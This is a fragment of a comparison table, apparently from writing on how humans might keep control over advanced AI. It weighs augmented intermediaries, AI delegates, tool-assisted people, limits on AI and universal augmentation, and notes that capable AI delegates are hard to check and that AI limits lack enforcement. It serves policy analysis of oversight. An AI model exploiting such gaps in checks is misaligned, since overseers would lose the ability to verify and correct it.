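| Augmented intermediaries | Unproven; no implant has raised a healthy person's general abilities | At risk from decoders and AI suggestions | Uncertain, but they start with human values | Probably at first; less certain in later generations | Partly, with narrow mandates, varied rivals and logs |
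| AI delegates | Probably, if they are advanced AI themselves | Only if they report wishes correctly; evidence on individuals is mixed | Depends on their training | No need for the implant exemption, but suppliers have interests | Easy to appoint, test and replace; hard to check once very capable |
| Unaugmented people with AI tools | Yes if AI stays a tool; otherwise only in slow or simple matters | Mostly, though tools can sway them | Yes | They are unaugmented themselves | Yes, through existing institutions |
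| Limits on AI | The AI stays within reach, if the limit holds | Unaffected | Unaffected | Depends on whose abilities set the limit | Not yet; no agreed measure, inspector or penalty |
| Augmentation for everyone | Unproven; may only buy time | At risk across the whole population | Uncertain, with no comparison group | No separate class of intermediaries, but those who decline may lose out | Most people could check the AI themselves; those who decline would need protection |
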